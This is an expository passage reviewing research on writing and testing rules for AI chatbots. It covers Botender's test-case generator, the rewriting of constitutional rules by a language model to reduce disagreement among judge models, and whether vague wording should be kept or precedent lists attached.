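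To test the generator, Kuo and colleagues asked 90 people to compare Botender's cases with ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. When asked whether people might disagree about the bot's reply, they gave Botender's cases an average rating of 3.9 and the ordinary ones 3.2. These ratings are predictions, and the study did not check whether people actually disagreed more about the replies in Botender's cases.

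Thirty-one members of six communities then used Botender for five days. They made 137 proposals, put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 cases. They were responding to a specific case in 59% of edits and to a general concern in 37%. One group hesitated to approve a bot designed to "gaslight" people after seeing its replies dismiss their feelings. Participants rated the cases 6.3 out of 7 for revealing improvements and 5.5 for revealing differences of opinion. Some participants in the smaller groups found little to disagree about.

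Kuo and colleagues report that Botender's generator wrote 95% of the saved cases. This is weaker evidence of the cases' quality than it sounds, because the system displayed generated cases automatically and people had to vote on at least one case before saving an edit. The field study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the cases helped the communities write better instructions.

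### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

People do the rewriting in Botender, but He and colleagues had a language model rewrite rules to remove disagreements between different readings of the same rule. They wrote twelve instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from the principles judges use to read statutes. One instruction is to interpret the rule narrowly, and another is to interpret it broadly. They gave a single judge model each instruction in turn to create a panel of twelve interpreters.

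The researchers gave the rewriting model three scenarios on which the panel disagreed strongly, and the model proposed ten new versions of the rule. The procedure kept the version with the lowest average entropy on a separate set of scenarios, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In a second method, they trained the rewriting model with rewards for producing agreement and for staying close to the original wording.

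They tried both methods on the five of the 56 rules that had divided the panel most. The table gives the average entropy of the panel's verdicts on 5,000 new scenarios, using the best rewrite of each rule. The rules are slightly shortened.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
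| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce these risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

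The entropy fell by 72% to 95%. An average of 0.413 would result if one of the twelve interpreters dissented on every scenario, and an average of 0.033 if one dissented on about 8% of scenarios and all twelve agreed on the others.

Some of this agreement may come from a change in what the rules require. The original torture rule requires every response to oppose torture, so a pancake recipe arguably breaks it by not mentioning torture. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning torture, so the recipe plainly complies. The next two rewrites also turn a duty to respect something into a ban on violating it. Most everyday chatbot conversations don't come close to breaking such bans, which makes agreement easy.

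Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for the rewrites in the table a majority saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge some small shifts. You can check for these by treating the two wordings as candidate rules and searching for cases where they give different verdicts. The rule's author can then say which verdict they meant.

The paper's formal goal is to reduce disagreement on the worst scenario, but its procedure chose rewrites by their average disagreement, which can be low even when the panel is evenly split on a few cases. All twelve interpreters were the same model with different instructions, so another company's model might interpret the new wording differently.

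The second remedy is to keep the rule's wording and tell every judge how to read it. He and colleagues tested this with five models and five rules. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction, but the effect of each instruction depended on the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring "humanity's benefit". An instruction therefore needs to be tested on the rule it will be used with. It can also change the verdicts, since telling every judge to read "harm" narrowly in effect turns the vague rule "avoid causing harm" into rule N.

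### Whether to remove a divergence

If two rival rules such as B and C disagree, you have to choose between them or find a better rule. If two readings of a single rule disagree, you can also leave the wording as it is. Lawyers have defended broad standards such as "reasonable care" for centuries, and He and colleagues give two of the usual reasons.

One argument for vague wording is that it helps people reach agreement, because each side can read its preferred meaning into the text. Dong and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in online debates, though legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

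The other reason, flexibility, seems stronger. The phrase "serious harm" in rule B covers cases that a list of injuries and illnesses would miss. For example, someone might have to break a promise in order to rescue a friend who is stranded in a blizzard but neither injured nor ill. If you replaced the phrase with the list, everyone would apply the rule in the same way only until such a case arose.

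Whoever applies a broad standard has to decide what it means. In law that is often a judge, who follows earlier decisions and whose ruling a higher court can overturn. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour. He et al. argue that AI training has no comparable safeguards, which makes ambiguity more dangerous there. This is a good argument for precise wording when a model applies a rule alone in millions of conversations. It is weaker for a hospital committee that meets once a month, knows its patients and can reconsider a decision.

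People's verdicts can help you decide which divergences to remove. If nearly everyone would permit breaking a promise made at gunpoint, the rule should permit it. If people remain divided after careful thought, as they might about the piano, a rewrite that makes the judges agree will settle a moral question without anyone openly deciding it. Someone with the authority to decide should do so and record the reason, or the rule should explicitly leave the question open and name who decides. An exception for a very unusual case may not be worth the extra clause.

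A rule's author can keep a broad term such as "serious harm" and attach a list of decided cases, much as courts rely on precedent. The list might include a stroke as serious and a missed train as not serious. A judge ruling on a broken wrist can compare it with both, and the author can add the decision to the list.
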